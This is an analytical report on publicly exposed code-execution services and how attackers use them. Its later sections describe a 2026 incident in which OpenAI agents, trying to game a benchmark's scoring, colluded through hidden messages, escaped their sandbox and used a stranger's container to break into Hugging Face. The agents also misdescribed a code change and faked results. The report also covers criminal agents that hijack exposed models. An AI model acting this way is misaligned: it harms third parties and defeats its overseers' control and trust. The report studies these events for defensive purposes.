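Wiz's *State of Code Security in 2025* reports that self-hosted runners that persist between jobs leave 35% of enterprises open to attack. The data come from Wiz's own products in 2024 and cover hundreds of thousands of code repositories on GitHub and similar sites. Wiz warns that an intruder could move from one project to others. Such an attack could begin with a stolen employee password, and Wiz does not say how many of the runners accept jobs from the public, so the 35% can't be read as the share of enterprises with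 publicly exposed runners.

### MCP servers

Like many of the older services, MCP servers first ran on users' own computers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authentication rules changed as people put servers on the internet. The original specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication. A March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Many servers instead use something simpler, such as a fixed key, and many use no authentication.

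In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested how live MCP servers behaved as well as whether they required a login. Padilla gathered candidates from 11 sources, including software directories, certificate logs and search engines, and contacted them in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and tested 414 of them in detail, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. Across all 640, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered operating-system command execution without authentication.

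The 91.8% includes some servers that required a fixed key, although Padilla sometimes calls these servers "unauthenticated". The run of 21 July gives a more relevant figure, because Padilla also recorded that 106 of the 464 servers confirmed that day, or about 23%, let anyone call their tools without a credential. Padilla also found keys that were empty or predictable, so the share with no effective protection was probably somewhat higher.

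Padilla's method is also biased towards open servers, because Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed an opening exchange with a caller who gave no credentials. This excluded servers that require a login straight away, which are the ones most likely to use OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues had already published a larger count in May 2026. They started with 28,715 candidates from two search engines and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were genuine. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

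Having OAuth doesn't make a server secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each server's login process. They excluded most OAuth servers for practical reasons, so the result may not apply to the rest.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied servers listed in the public MCP registry, a directory where people can find and install them. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for patterns that suggest a weakness, without contacting any running server. The search flagged 9.57% of the 14,353 servers for unauthenticated exposure. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand, judged 30 correct, and reduced the estimate in proportion, to 6.83%.

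| Population | Date | Number examined | Share without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live servers found through two search engines | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Live servers confirmed from 11 sources | 21 July 2026 | 464 | About 23% |
| Source code listed in the public registry | August 2026 | 14,353 | 6.83%, after correction, with settings that could expose a server |

The registry figure of 6.83% is lower largely because it describes programs that developers publish, while the other two figures describe servers that were running and reachable. People may install a published program on thousands of machines or none, and many such programs run only on their user's own computer. Kraishan's category also includes programs that accept connections from any network, even though a home router or firewall may keep strangers from reaching the installed copy.

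The gap between the two live counts is harder to explain, especially because Padilla's selection should have raised the open share. The two studies used different sources and may have tested for authentication at different points. Padilla counted only servers that let a stranger use a tool, but some servers show anyone their list of tools and require a key to use them. Zhou and colleagues' sample is much larger, so 40.55% is the better estimate for servers that search engines can find, though it should not be applied to all MCP servers.

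The most relevant open servers here are those with a tool that runs code. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, although one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Even a forgotten demonstration with nothing to leak could be a foothold if it can run commands, but they did not report how many can.

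Padilla's 687 command-running tools are the closest figure available, but one server can offer several such tools, so the number of servers must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Padilla identified the tools largely from their names and descriptions. Some may run commands only inside a well-isolated sandbox, and others may not work. This kind of matching can produce many false matches. In Kraishan's results, hand checks confirmed only 7 of the 42 code passages flagged as letting outsiders inject commands. That search looked for a different problem, so its error rate can't be applied to Padilla's count.

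In the July runs, Padilla rated 17, 41 and 35 servers "critical", or between 9% and 12% of those confirmed each time. Padilla at one point defines this group as servers that run commands without authentication, but elsewhere gives the same rating to other serious flaws. The share of confirmed servers that would run a stranger's commands may therefore have been around a tenth or less, an estimate based on a few dozen cases.

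Many of the servers also seemed to be short-lived. Of the 464 confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla suggests that developers often start a server for a test and then remove it. That is plausible, but the method may account for part of the change. The number of confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July, from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. Real growth is unlikely to explain that increase, so the count probably depended heavily on how each run went. A server that was restarting or slow to respond would also have counted as gone.

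Other servers may have moved, since Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 registry entries with more than one version had changed the host in their listed address. In Padilla's data, servers with a critical rating disappeared less often than servers overall, with 9 of 41 gone after three days. That would make them more stable footholds, but with only 41 servers, the difference could easily shrink in a larger study.

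Padilla cites a May 2026 search by Censys that returned about 21,000 public MCP endpoints. The 640 confirmed servers amount to about 3% of that number and are not a random sample. Despite the similar total, the 21,643 registry entries are a separate count, of published programs rather than running services.

Padilla, an independent researcher, built the scanning and testing tools and checked the reported flaws alone. The paper lists the risk of confirmation bias and gives no measured error rates for the tests. The tools are public, so others can repeat the work. Padilla reported 68 flaws to developers, and 19 of them are now public. Those disclosures are good evidence that real servers have serious flaws, but they don't make the percentages more representative.

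### Figures that are still missing

There is no sound estimate of how many serverless functions run code submitted by strangers. Nor is there one for hosted sandboxes or for one-off programs such as the one OpenAI's agent used on Modal, which none of these studies tried to count. There is a reasonable estimate of how many MCP servers listed by search engines lack authentication, but not of how many would also run a stranger's code. The recent CI surveys measure weak workflows in several ways but do not establish how many self-hosted runners accept jobs from outsiders.

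Providers could supply some of these numbers more easily than outside researchers. GitHub should be able to tell from its records which public projects use self-hosted runners, and a cloud company can see which of its customers' functions require no login. Finding out which of those functions run code sent by callers would be harder, because that depends on each customer's program.

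## What attackers do with services left open

Researchers study the misuse of open services mostly with honeypots, because a scan can count those services but can't show whether strangers are misusing them. A honeypot is a decoy with no real users, so almost everyone who contacts it is a scanner, a researcher or an intruder. It can show how soon visitors arrive, how often they return and, if it gives them access, what they want.

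Decoy systems can't show how many real systems are compromised. Researchers usually restore a decoy after each break-in, so it can record hundreds of attacks in a month, whereas a real machine might have a single intruder who stays. Some intruders also recognise decoys and leave.

What researchers can observe also depends on the type of decoy. Some decoys run the real software, which lets researchers watch what an intruder does after getting in, but the researchers have to stop the intruder from harming anyone else. Others run nothing and only imitate the software with prepared replies. These are safer and cheaper but mostly record the first few steps of an attack.

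### Four weeks in 2021

Just after their internet scan, Karl and colleagues put real copies of the same 18 applications online without authentication, each on its own modest rented server, from 9 June to 7 July 2021. They counted an attack only if a visitor ran a command on the server, and they treated all commands from one address within 15 minutes as one attack. When a server's processor or network use rose suspiciously, they shut it down and restored a clean copy.

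The 2,195 recorded attacks came from 160 addresses. Intruders got into seven of the 18 applications. Five were code-execution services, and the other two were the website systems WordPress and Grav.

| Application | Type | Attacks | Different attacks | Hours to first attack | Average hours between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | CI | 4 | 3 | 172.4 | 159.9 |
| Docker | Cluster manager | 132 | 12 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
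| Hadoop | Cluster manager | 1,921 | 49 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| JupyterLab | Notebook | 29 | 13 | 133.7 | 22.6 |
| Jupyter Notebook | Notebook | 99 | 50 | 48.0 | 6.7 |
| Grav | Website system | 1 | 1 | 355.1 | 355.1 |
| WordPress | Website system | 9 | 4 | 2.8 | 70.7 |

Hadoop received 88% of the attacks, largely because a few intruders kept returning. One of them attacked it 719 times, and the five busiest made about two thirds of all the attacks in the study. When Karl and colleagues grouped attacks that shared an address or ran the same code and counted each group once, Hadoop and Jupyter Notebook each had 50.

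The times to first attack are less reliable than the average intervals between attacks for applications that were attacked many times, because each first-attack time describes one event on one server. An attacker broke into WordPress within three hours, but the next attack came more than a week later, and Karl and colleagues attribute the early attack to chance. On average, an open Hadoop server was attacked about every 20 minutes, and an open Jupyter Notebook several times a day.

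The other 11 applications had no break-ins, even though the scan had found hundreds of open copies of some of them. Criminals evidently don't attack each product in proportion to how many copies are exposed. Their targets also change. Nobody broke into the Kubernetes decoy in 2021, but by late 2025 criminal groups were routinely attacking open Kubernetes systems.

Most of the open machines found in the scan stayed open for weeks. If attackers targeted real Hadoop servers roughly as often as the decoy, they were probably already using many of the 556 open ones.

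Karl and colleagues examined a random sample of the break-ins by hand and found that most were for cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computer without permission to mine cryptocurrency. A mining program earns small payments for performing long series of calculations. This suits an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, because it makes money from the machine's processor and electricity even if the machine holds no data worth selling. One visitor instead repeatedly tried to shut down the JupyterLab server, apparently to protect it from everyone else.

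### How intruders find open services

An intruder can find open services by scanning the internet or by looking up the results of somebody else's scan. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) tested how much such lookups matter, using 33 addresses at Stanford University. They hid the services on eight addresses from the search engines Censys and Shodan, and let one engine or the other find a service on each of 18 more. They also hid the remaining seven during the test, but both engines had listed those before.

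Web services at the previously listed addresses received 7.3 times as much malicious traffic per hour as those at the hidden addresses. Web services that Censys had newly listed received four times as much. Listed remote-login services received at most 2.8 times as much as hidden ones. Izhikevich and colleagues counted traffic as malicious if it tried to log in, get around a login or change something on the machine.

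Because cloud companies reuse addresses, a new customer may inherit the attention a previous customer attracted. The test used ordinary web and login services on a university network, so the exact multiples may not hold for notebooks or cluster managers in the cloud. But about 89% of the addresses that contacted the researchers' cloud decoys also contacted their university decoys, which suggests that the same people were looking at both.

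Keeping a service out of search engines like Censys and Shodan wouldn't hide it for long. An intruder got into the Hadoop decoy in less than an hour, much sooner than either engine usually finds a new server, so the intruder was probably scanning the internet directly.

Izhikevich and colleagues also found that identical decoys in the same cloud region could attract very different visitors. One of four decoys in Singapore received traffic from about a thousand times as many addresses on one Mexican network as the others did. Karl and colleagues had only one server per application, so some of their figures might have been quite different if the server had been at a neighbouring address.

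### Decoys that imitate AI services

Most of the honeypot results from 2025 and 2026 concern model servers, and most of the decoys only imitate real servers. The totals are much larger than the 2,195 attacks from 2021, but they are counts of requests or visits, few of which would have harmed a real server.

The security company GreyNoise reported 91,403 "attack sessions" on its imitation Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of these in eleven days. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to learn which of more than 70 AI models would reply. GreyNoise believes professional criminals were compiling a list of servers that would let them use commercial models at someone else's expense. This is plausible because both addresses had a long record of attacks on other software. GreyNoise also describes a campaign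 from 62 other IP addresses, which it thinks was probably run by security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days from 29 June, two at a cloud company and two at a university. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, including 63,690 from a single address to one decoy. About 79% of the requests only asked for information about the server or its models. Another 19% were prompts, mostly simple sums and greetings that would show whether a model worked. The remaining 1.4% tried to add, change or delete models. A few visitors tried to run code or start a mining program, but the decoys could not run either.

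People who wanted to use a model for real work would have given up once they noticed that the decoy couldn't give useful answers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much free computing strangers take from real model servers.

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated 14 AI services, including notebooks, on one server for eight weeks between May and July. The first visitors arrived within hours. In all, 2,342 addresses sent 24,192 requests, and 71% of the addresses sent only one. Three addresses sent a total of 601 requests carrying a program for stealing passwords and cloud access keys, all aimed at the imitation of LiteLLM. A second version of the program, which covered more cloud systems, appeared three days after the first, so somebody was still developing it.

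Hammouchi and Lenzini studied one server and do not generalize from it to the whole internet. They also give no separate results for the notebook. Elzer and colleagues mention a third project, HIVE-AI, which received 16,682 requests in 20 days at one site. Across the three projects, decoys averaged roughly 430 to 870 requests each per day. An exposed AI service is therefore likely to receive requests on its first day, though most visitors will only inspect it.

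### Campaigns against notebooks

Criminals have attacked open notebooks for years. In 2022, Aqua Security put a decoy notebook online, and most of the intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining programs, according to Dark Reading's *Data Scientists, Watch Out*. One tried ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them.

Researchers at Cado Security discovered the Qubitstrike campaign, which became public in October 2023, when an intruder entered their Jupyter decoy. According to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*, the intruder's program mined cryptocurrency, copied the access keys for cloud accounts and tried to spread to connected machines. Cado had planted a set of keys on the decoy, and Darktrace, which now owns Cado, reports that the intruder soon tried to use them. The intruder could therefore also use the notebook as a possible way into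 the owner's cloud account, which might have far more computing power.

Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn* (2023) attributes the campaign to a Tunisian hacker. The connection came from an IP address in Tunisia, but attackers often work through other people's machines, so the address is weak evidence of where the attacker was.

In the Panamorfi campaign of 2024, attackers used the network connections of open notebooks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's August alert, *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024), describes how they made the notebooks flood other servers with connection requests, which can stop those servers from working. The harm fell mainly on third parties, as it would if an agent used a notebook as a relay for attacks.

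Gould (2025) reported another campaign in March 2025 that installed mining programs on both Windows and Linux machines, again after an intruder entered a Jupyter decoy. In July, a user of Jupyter's discussion forum asked how malware called Koske had got into "misconfigured" notebook servers. One of the people behind the original Koske report replied in the thread, *Koske malware*, that the owners had connected JupyterLab to the internet without a login.

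These accounts show that criminals kept exploiting exposed Jupyter servers long after Jupyter adopted safer defaults. None of them includes a victim count. Researchers can use a decoy to learn that a campaign exists and what its programs do, but they see only one machine from the inside and have to guess at the rest of the campaign.

### Campaigns against AI clusters

An intruder gains more from a computing cluster than from a single notebook. Ray is free software that divides AI work among many machines. Its makers designed it for private networks and leave owners to restrict access, so anyone who can reach an unprotected Ray system can send it jobs. Security databases list this missing authentication as a flaw, but the makers dispute that, and no update removes it.

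The security company Oligo described a campaign against Ray in March 2024, after seeing attacks from late 2023 onwards. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a second campaign by a different group, discovered in November 2025, that may have begun in September 2024. The attack mined cryptocurrency on clusters on several continents and spread by itself from cluster to cluster.

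Some of the clusters had A100 graphics processors, data-centre chips that rent for three or four dollars an hour, and one had a terabyte of memory. Hardware that mines quickly can often run a large model too, so an agent might want the same processors that miners do. Lumelsky and Elbaz therefore provide direct evidence that at least some exposed services have hardware that a typical notebook or build machine lacks.

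Oligo, which sells protection for such systems, refers to a "global campaign" but doesn't say how many clusters the group controlled. Its figure of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers counts reachable machines, some of them decoys, and Oligo says only that a portion were open or already compromised.

A campaign by a group called TeamPCP is better documented. The group attacked Docker, Kubernetes, Ray and other systems in December 2025. The campaign peaked around Christmas Day and then went largely quiet. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) identified 185 compromised servers in the Docker part of the campaign. The group used its machines to relay traffic, scan for more victims, steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Nearly all of these machines were in Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

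Morag calls the campaign massive, but the only confirmed figure is 185 servers, though there were surely more. The mining seems to have earned little, and the stolen data mattered more. The group published part of it, including a file of more than two million job applicants' records from a Vietnamese recruitment site.

### Rivals on the same machine

Because anyone can enter an open service, the first intruder rarely has it alone for long. Two mining programs on one machine share its processor, so each earns less, and criminals remove their competitors' programs as a result. Karl and colleagues saw one miner in 2021 that shut down other intruders' programs before it began mining. Qubitstrike did the same in 2023. The group behind the second Ray campaign also tried to stop its rivals from getting back in, and sometimes shut down the owners' programs too.

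SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a program that came to light on 28 April 2026 and spreads by itself between exposed cloud systems. One of its first actions on each new machine is to look for and delete TeamPCP's programs. It then reports to its operator whether it has replaced TeamPCP. It steals passwords and access keys but, unusually for this kind of program, does not mine cryptocurrency. SentinelLABS suspects a former TeamPCP member but has no firm evidence.

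An AI agent that used an open service as a foothold would face the same competition. Another intruder might delete its files, stop its programs or lock it out, whether or not the intruder knew they belonged to an AI. The risk would depend on what the agent was doing. An agent running a model would be the kind of competitor that miners look for, but a rival might not notice a relay, or might leave it alone because it wasn't in the way.

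Competition can also help the first intruder, who may keep a machine longer by shutting the others out. A later scan would then count the service as fixed, even though the intruder was still using it.

### What simple automation can hold

Criminals haven't needed much skill to keep hijacked machines working for them. Morag finds little new in TeamPCP's methods. The group mostly copied its programs and changed them lightly, probably with help from AI, and its strength lay in automating well-known attacks. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote parts of the programs used against Ray, judging by the code's style and superfluous comments. In both cases, people seem to have been in charge and used AI to help them program.

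Automation helps these campaigns survive losses. When an owner closes one machine, the programs keep looking for others. Losing a site that distributes the programs may also interrupt a campaign only briefly. After Oligo reported the second Ray campaign, the website hosting the campaign's programs removed them on 5 November 2025, and the group was operating from another site by 10 November. The group's code repository on the new site was taken down on 17 November, and the group created another the same day. The Kinsing mining campaign had been active since early 2020 and was still spreading in mid-2021, when Karl and colleagues saw it move from Docker to Hadoop.

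An agent able to run the same kind of program could presumably keep control of a changing collection of machines too, without any advance in hacking. It is less certain that the agent could do more with them than a miner does. Each machine in a mining operation works almost independently, so losing one costs the thief only that machine's earnings. A large model divided among several machines needs all of them at once, with fast connections between them, and it stops if one disappears. Past criminal operations are therefore good evidence that simple programs can keep control of many unreliable relays and small computers, but much weaker evidence that anyone could keep a large model running on them.

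## Recorded cases of AI agents using exposed services

In the campaigns described so far, people picked the targets and left the repetitive work to programs. Far fewer records describe AI agents taking over an exposed service on their own initiative. The most detailed is of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to carry out.

### The July 2026 attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible, as OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer to 198 of them.

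Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 of these later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

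The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server. There they found an application for running CyberGym, a similar security test, which a Modal customer had left open to everyone. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, using Hugging Face's records, puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the first recovered command run as root, the account with full control of a system, at 04:01 on an outside sandbox.

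The agents lost the foothold on 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its own systems that day and contacted Modal to have them removed from the customer's sandbox. The recovered actions stop at 14:14 UTC, so the agents had held the foothold for just under four and a half days.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

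| Date | Recovered actions | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents gain the foothold |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Agents find working Hugging Face logins |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents spread further, but many stop running early in the day |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts off access |

Hugging Face rounds the total number of actions to 17,600. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which says that it reconstructed the actions from logs retrieved from the foothold and then compared them with its own records. The company retrieved only some of the logs, so the agents must have taken more actions than it counted.

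The total averages about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which seems very few given that many of them ran for days. The count probably covers mainly actions that passed through the foothold, so it is better evidence of how heavily the agents used the foothold than of the size of the whole attack. More than a quarter of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

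Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agents always used a mode that only simulates the result when they sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems.

### What the agents did from the foothold

Hugging Face calls the application a base for control, staging and egress, meaning the agents directed the attack from it, prepared and stored material on it, and sent their outgoing traffic through it.

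OpenAI reports that the agents used the application's container to query outside services with logins that other people had accidentally made public. They forwarded requests through short-lived connections and returned results through websites where anyone can post text. They also published results on Hugging Face itself, where other agents could collect them. On 12 July, an agent working inside the container used a forged login to download a private 731-megabyte file of CyberGym material.

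Wijk and colleagues add that the agents did some of their online research through the container and built shared tools so that others could use it too. One agent noticed that the container gave access to email credentials. The agents could have used these to deceive people, but ethical constraints stopped them in that case. An exposed service may therefore hold secrets belonging to its owner that are worth more to an intruder than the machine itself.

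The container initially had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, the group of machines that the agents eventually entered. OpenAI reports that the agents later used stolen credentials to add the container to Hugging Face's private network, which let them get past restrictions on the company's source code. The network then treated the container as one of Hugging Face's own machines.

### Where the accounts differ

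Modal says its customer designed the application to run anyone's code. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters much the same (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI agrees that the application required no login, but says its model "exploited" it to gain root control of the container. Wijk and colleagues write that the customer "got hacked".

These descriptions may be compatible. If the application ran every visitor's code as root, the agent could have taken control just by submitting code, and missing authentication alone would explain the foothold. If the application restricted visitors' code, the agent must have found a way around the restrictions, so a software flaw also contributed. In its description of the episode, OpenAI doesn't specify which happened. A login would have been an obstacle either way, though perhaps not enough to stop agents that were collecting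 other people's credentials.

Even if there was no flaw, the owner had presumably invited strangers to run test programs, not to occupy the container for days while attacking another company. This makes the episode closer to a break-in than ordinary use of a public demonstration would be.

All the accounts agree that Modal's platform was not breached, but they are not independent on this point. OpenAI quotes Modal, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the extent of the security compromise. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Modal is wrong. Hugging Face's timeline was at first less clear about who was responsible. The version that skybrian copied in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describes the sandbox only as being on a third-party provider's infrastructure. The version that Schneier quotes specifies that a user of the provider was hosting it.

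Hugging Face also describes a single agent, whereas Wijk and colleagues count about 700. Hugging Face used its own records and the logs on the foothold, so hundreds of agents sharing one relay could easily have looked like one intruder. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' messages and could trace the messages to separate runs.

The two accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents already knew how to work out the hidden text. They mistakenly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it.

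### What they would have lacked without it

The agents could already reach the internet through the package server, but Wijk and colleagues describe the Modal application as a more convenient route. They quote OpenAI's explanation that the package server could handle only limited kinds of requests, while the container could run whole scripts and log in to outside services. The container also helped when the agents could not reach Hugging Face directly. Some had found that Hugging Face rejected them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server.

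On the evening of 12 July, an agent used the package server to download the same 731-megabyte file that another agent had already downloaded through the container, so the agents could have obtained at least that file without the foothold.

From 9 to 13 July, the agents also stored credentials, results and attack files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a login that was already public. They controlled the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face by leaving instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

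An agent that finds an exposed login can use it to set up a relay on someone else's machine, without needing to find an application that has no login. In May, OpenAI agents doing unrelated work found six publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and used one to set up a small relay on the site's application-hosting feature. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

The foothold alone did not get the agents into Hugging Face either. They also needed exposed user credentials to publish harmful datasets there, and flaws in the company's software to run code on its machines. In the extracts that skybrian copied, Hugging Face says a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, and attributes the agent's success largely to how many things it tried.

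Closing the application would therefore probably have made the attack slower and more awkward, and might have kept some agents from taking part. It is unlikely to have prevented the attack, because the agents had several days and several other routes, and they readily kept trying when things failed. Hugging Face says they lost their tools each time a short-lived environment restarted, then rebuilt them and carried on.

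The logs that the agents left on the foothold became Hugging Face's main evidence. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, but the company deciphered most of it with the help of an open-weight model. An intruder who spread the same work over many unrelated services might have left a record much harder to put together.

### Relay and staging, not replication

In these accounts, the agents used the service to relay traffic, run scripts, and stage files and results. None of the accounts reports that an agent copied model weights to the foothold or ran a model there. The models making the decisions remained at OpenAI.

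At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents in the attack stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended their runs. The foothold stayed available for more than a day afterwards, but the agents that had stopped did not continue from there. The number of recovered actions fell by about half from 11 July to 12 July. The attack had also found nothing useful about the scoring, which may explain part of the fall.

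The agents had also installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every few seconds. The script could presumably have kept checking after the agent that wrote it stopped. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, which did not require finding every machine the agents had accessed.

The agents may have been willing and able to copy themselves, but they were trying to pass a test, and a running copy of their model on a stranger's machine would not obviously have helped. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

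### Attacks through build systems

The agents also got code onto a CI system. On 13 July they used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and open a draft request to merge the change. OpenAI reports that this triggered Hugging Face's CI workflow, which ran code that sent out a signal. The change was never merged or released. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent had described its change inaccurately and made it sound harmless.

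The agents needed a stolen key to reach Hugging Face's CI system, so it was not an exposed service. The AI-driven campaign that Datadog reported earlier in 2026 is a closer example. It shows that automated attackers can get code onto CI runners at several organisations, but GitHub's machines are temporary, so they would suit an attacker stealing passwords better than an agent that needed a base for several days.

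### Criminals who borrow exposed models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent that came with its own tools and used exposed services to get a model, unlike the agents in the July attack, which already had a model and needed somewhere to work.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Symantec report published on 21 October. Symantec set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer, somebody sent it an AI agent's full set of instructions, evidently expecting a working model to follow them. The instructions covered about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets, stealing databases and managing groups of captured machines. They allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. A separate request contained a script for installing a miner for the cryptocurrency Monero and hiding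 it from the machine's owner.

The agent looked for model servers, gateways to commercial models, and MCP servers. Using these services let the operators run a model at the owner's expense, without an account that a model provider could close. According to Symantec, the borrowed model plans the attack, while the operators' own program scans, breaks into and mines on other victims' systems.

This arrangement weakens a safeguard that worked in July, when OpenAI could stop its agents by stopping its model. No single company can do that to an agent that uses whichever model it finds open. The agent still isn't replicating in the sense used here, because it doesn't carry model weights with it. It depends on strangers to keep their servers running, and its abilities may change whenever it switches models. Most of those servers seem to hold small models, which might struggle with a long, complicated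 attack.

Symantec's honeypot did not run the attackers' tools, so the evidence shows what the operators designed but not what they achieved. The 100,000 actions are a limit set in the instructions, and nobody has reported that the agent came near it. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but those figures cover all its visitors, not just these attackers. Poireault gives no count of victims or estimate of the money earned.

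Some press coverage made the agent sound more independent than it was. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, calls it rogue and describes it as recruiting other agents. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, is clearer that attackers built it to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Most of the services it looked for supply models or tools, so using one without permission is closer to stealing computing resources than to recruiting another agent.

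Similar cases preceded the one Symantec reported. The security research group Zenity Labs reports that on 20 March 2026 somebody sent an exposed Ollama server the complete instructions for Strix, a well-known AI agent for testing security, and aimed it at another organisation's live website. On 12 June the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Three security companies reported the same basic method within about seven months. Symantec says that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent lets less skilled people run a broad attack.

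Sysdig also mentions a case it documented in May, in which an attacker's AI agent started from a single known software flaw. The flaw appears to have been in Marimo, a notebook program. If so, an attacker has already used an AI agent against a notebook, although through a bug that an update can fix.

### Whose wishes the agents were following

The agents that Symantec, Zenity Labs and Sysdig describe seem to have been doing what their operators wanted, so these cases belong with the earlier mining campaigns. The difference is that the operators could hand over more of the work. The agents might have become somewhat harder to stop, but there is no sign that they had escaped their operators' control.

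OpenAI's agents were acting against their developer's wishes, and many knew it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents reasoned that they had permission to attack only the test target, not Hugging Face. At least one refused to join for ethical reasons, but over 90% of those that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack took part. The agents said they wanted to help their "peers", and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others.

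Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left the connection open. The models mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents knew they were going beyond their task.

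The models got in through weak passwords and services without authentication. But the services were the targets of these attacks, and Xinhua doesn't mention the models using them to attack anyone else. It also doesn't say whether any were code-execution services. The incidents are better evidence that agents readily find and use services without authentication than that they seek out footholds.

The distinction affects who can prevent the next case. Developers can change how they train, confine and monitor their own agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are doing, but that will have little effect on a criminal who runs an agent on someone else's model. The distinction also affects legal responsibility. Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the main American law against computer intrusion, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that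 escaped in 1988. A prosecutor who caught the operators in Symantec's case would have an obvious defendant with a clear purpose, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted an attack on Hugging Face.

### How far the evidence goes

The July attack is enough to show that AI agents can find an exposed code-execution service, take control of it and use it for days without human direction. Hugging Face, which had the logs, OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, and Modal, which had the customer, agree that the application was open and that the agents ran code on it and used it to attack Hugging Face. Each company had reasons to blame someone else, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting any one of them.

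Details that only one company could check are less certain. Wijk and colleagues provide some outside scrutiny of OpenAI's account, but they spent only six days on its premises and agreed to let the company remove non-public information. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately faked, apparently as small tests. Wijk and colleagues write that they did not study the takeover of the Modal application in detail, so the evidence about the foothold comes mostly from the companies.

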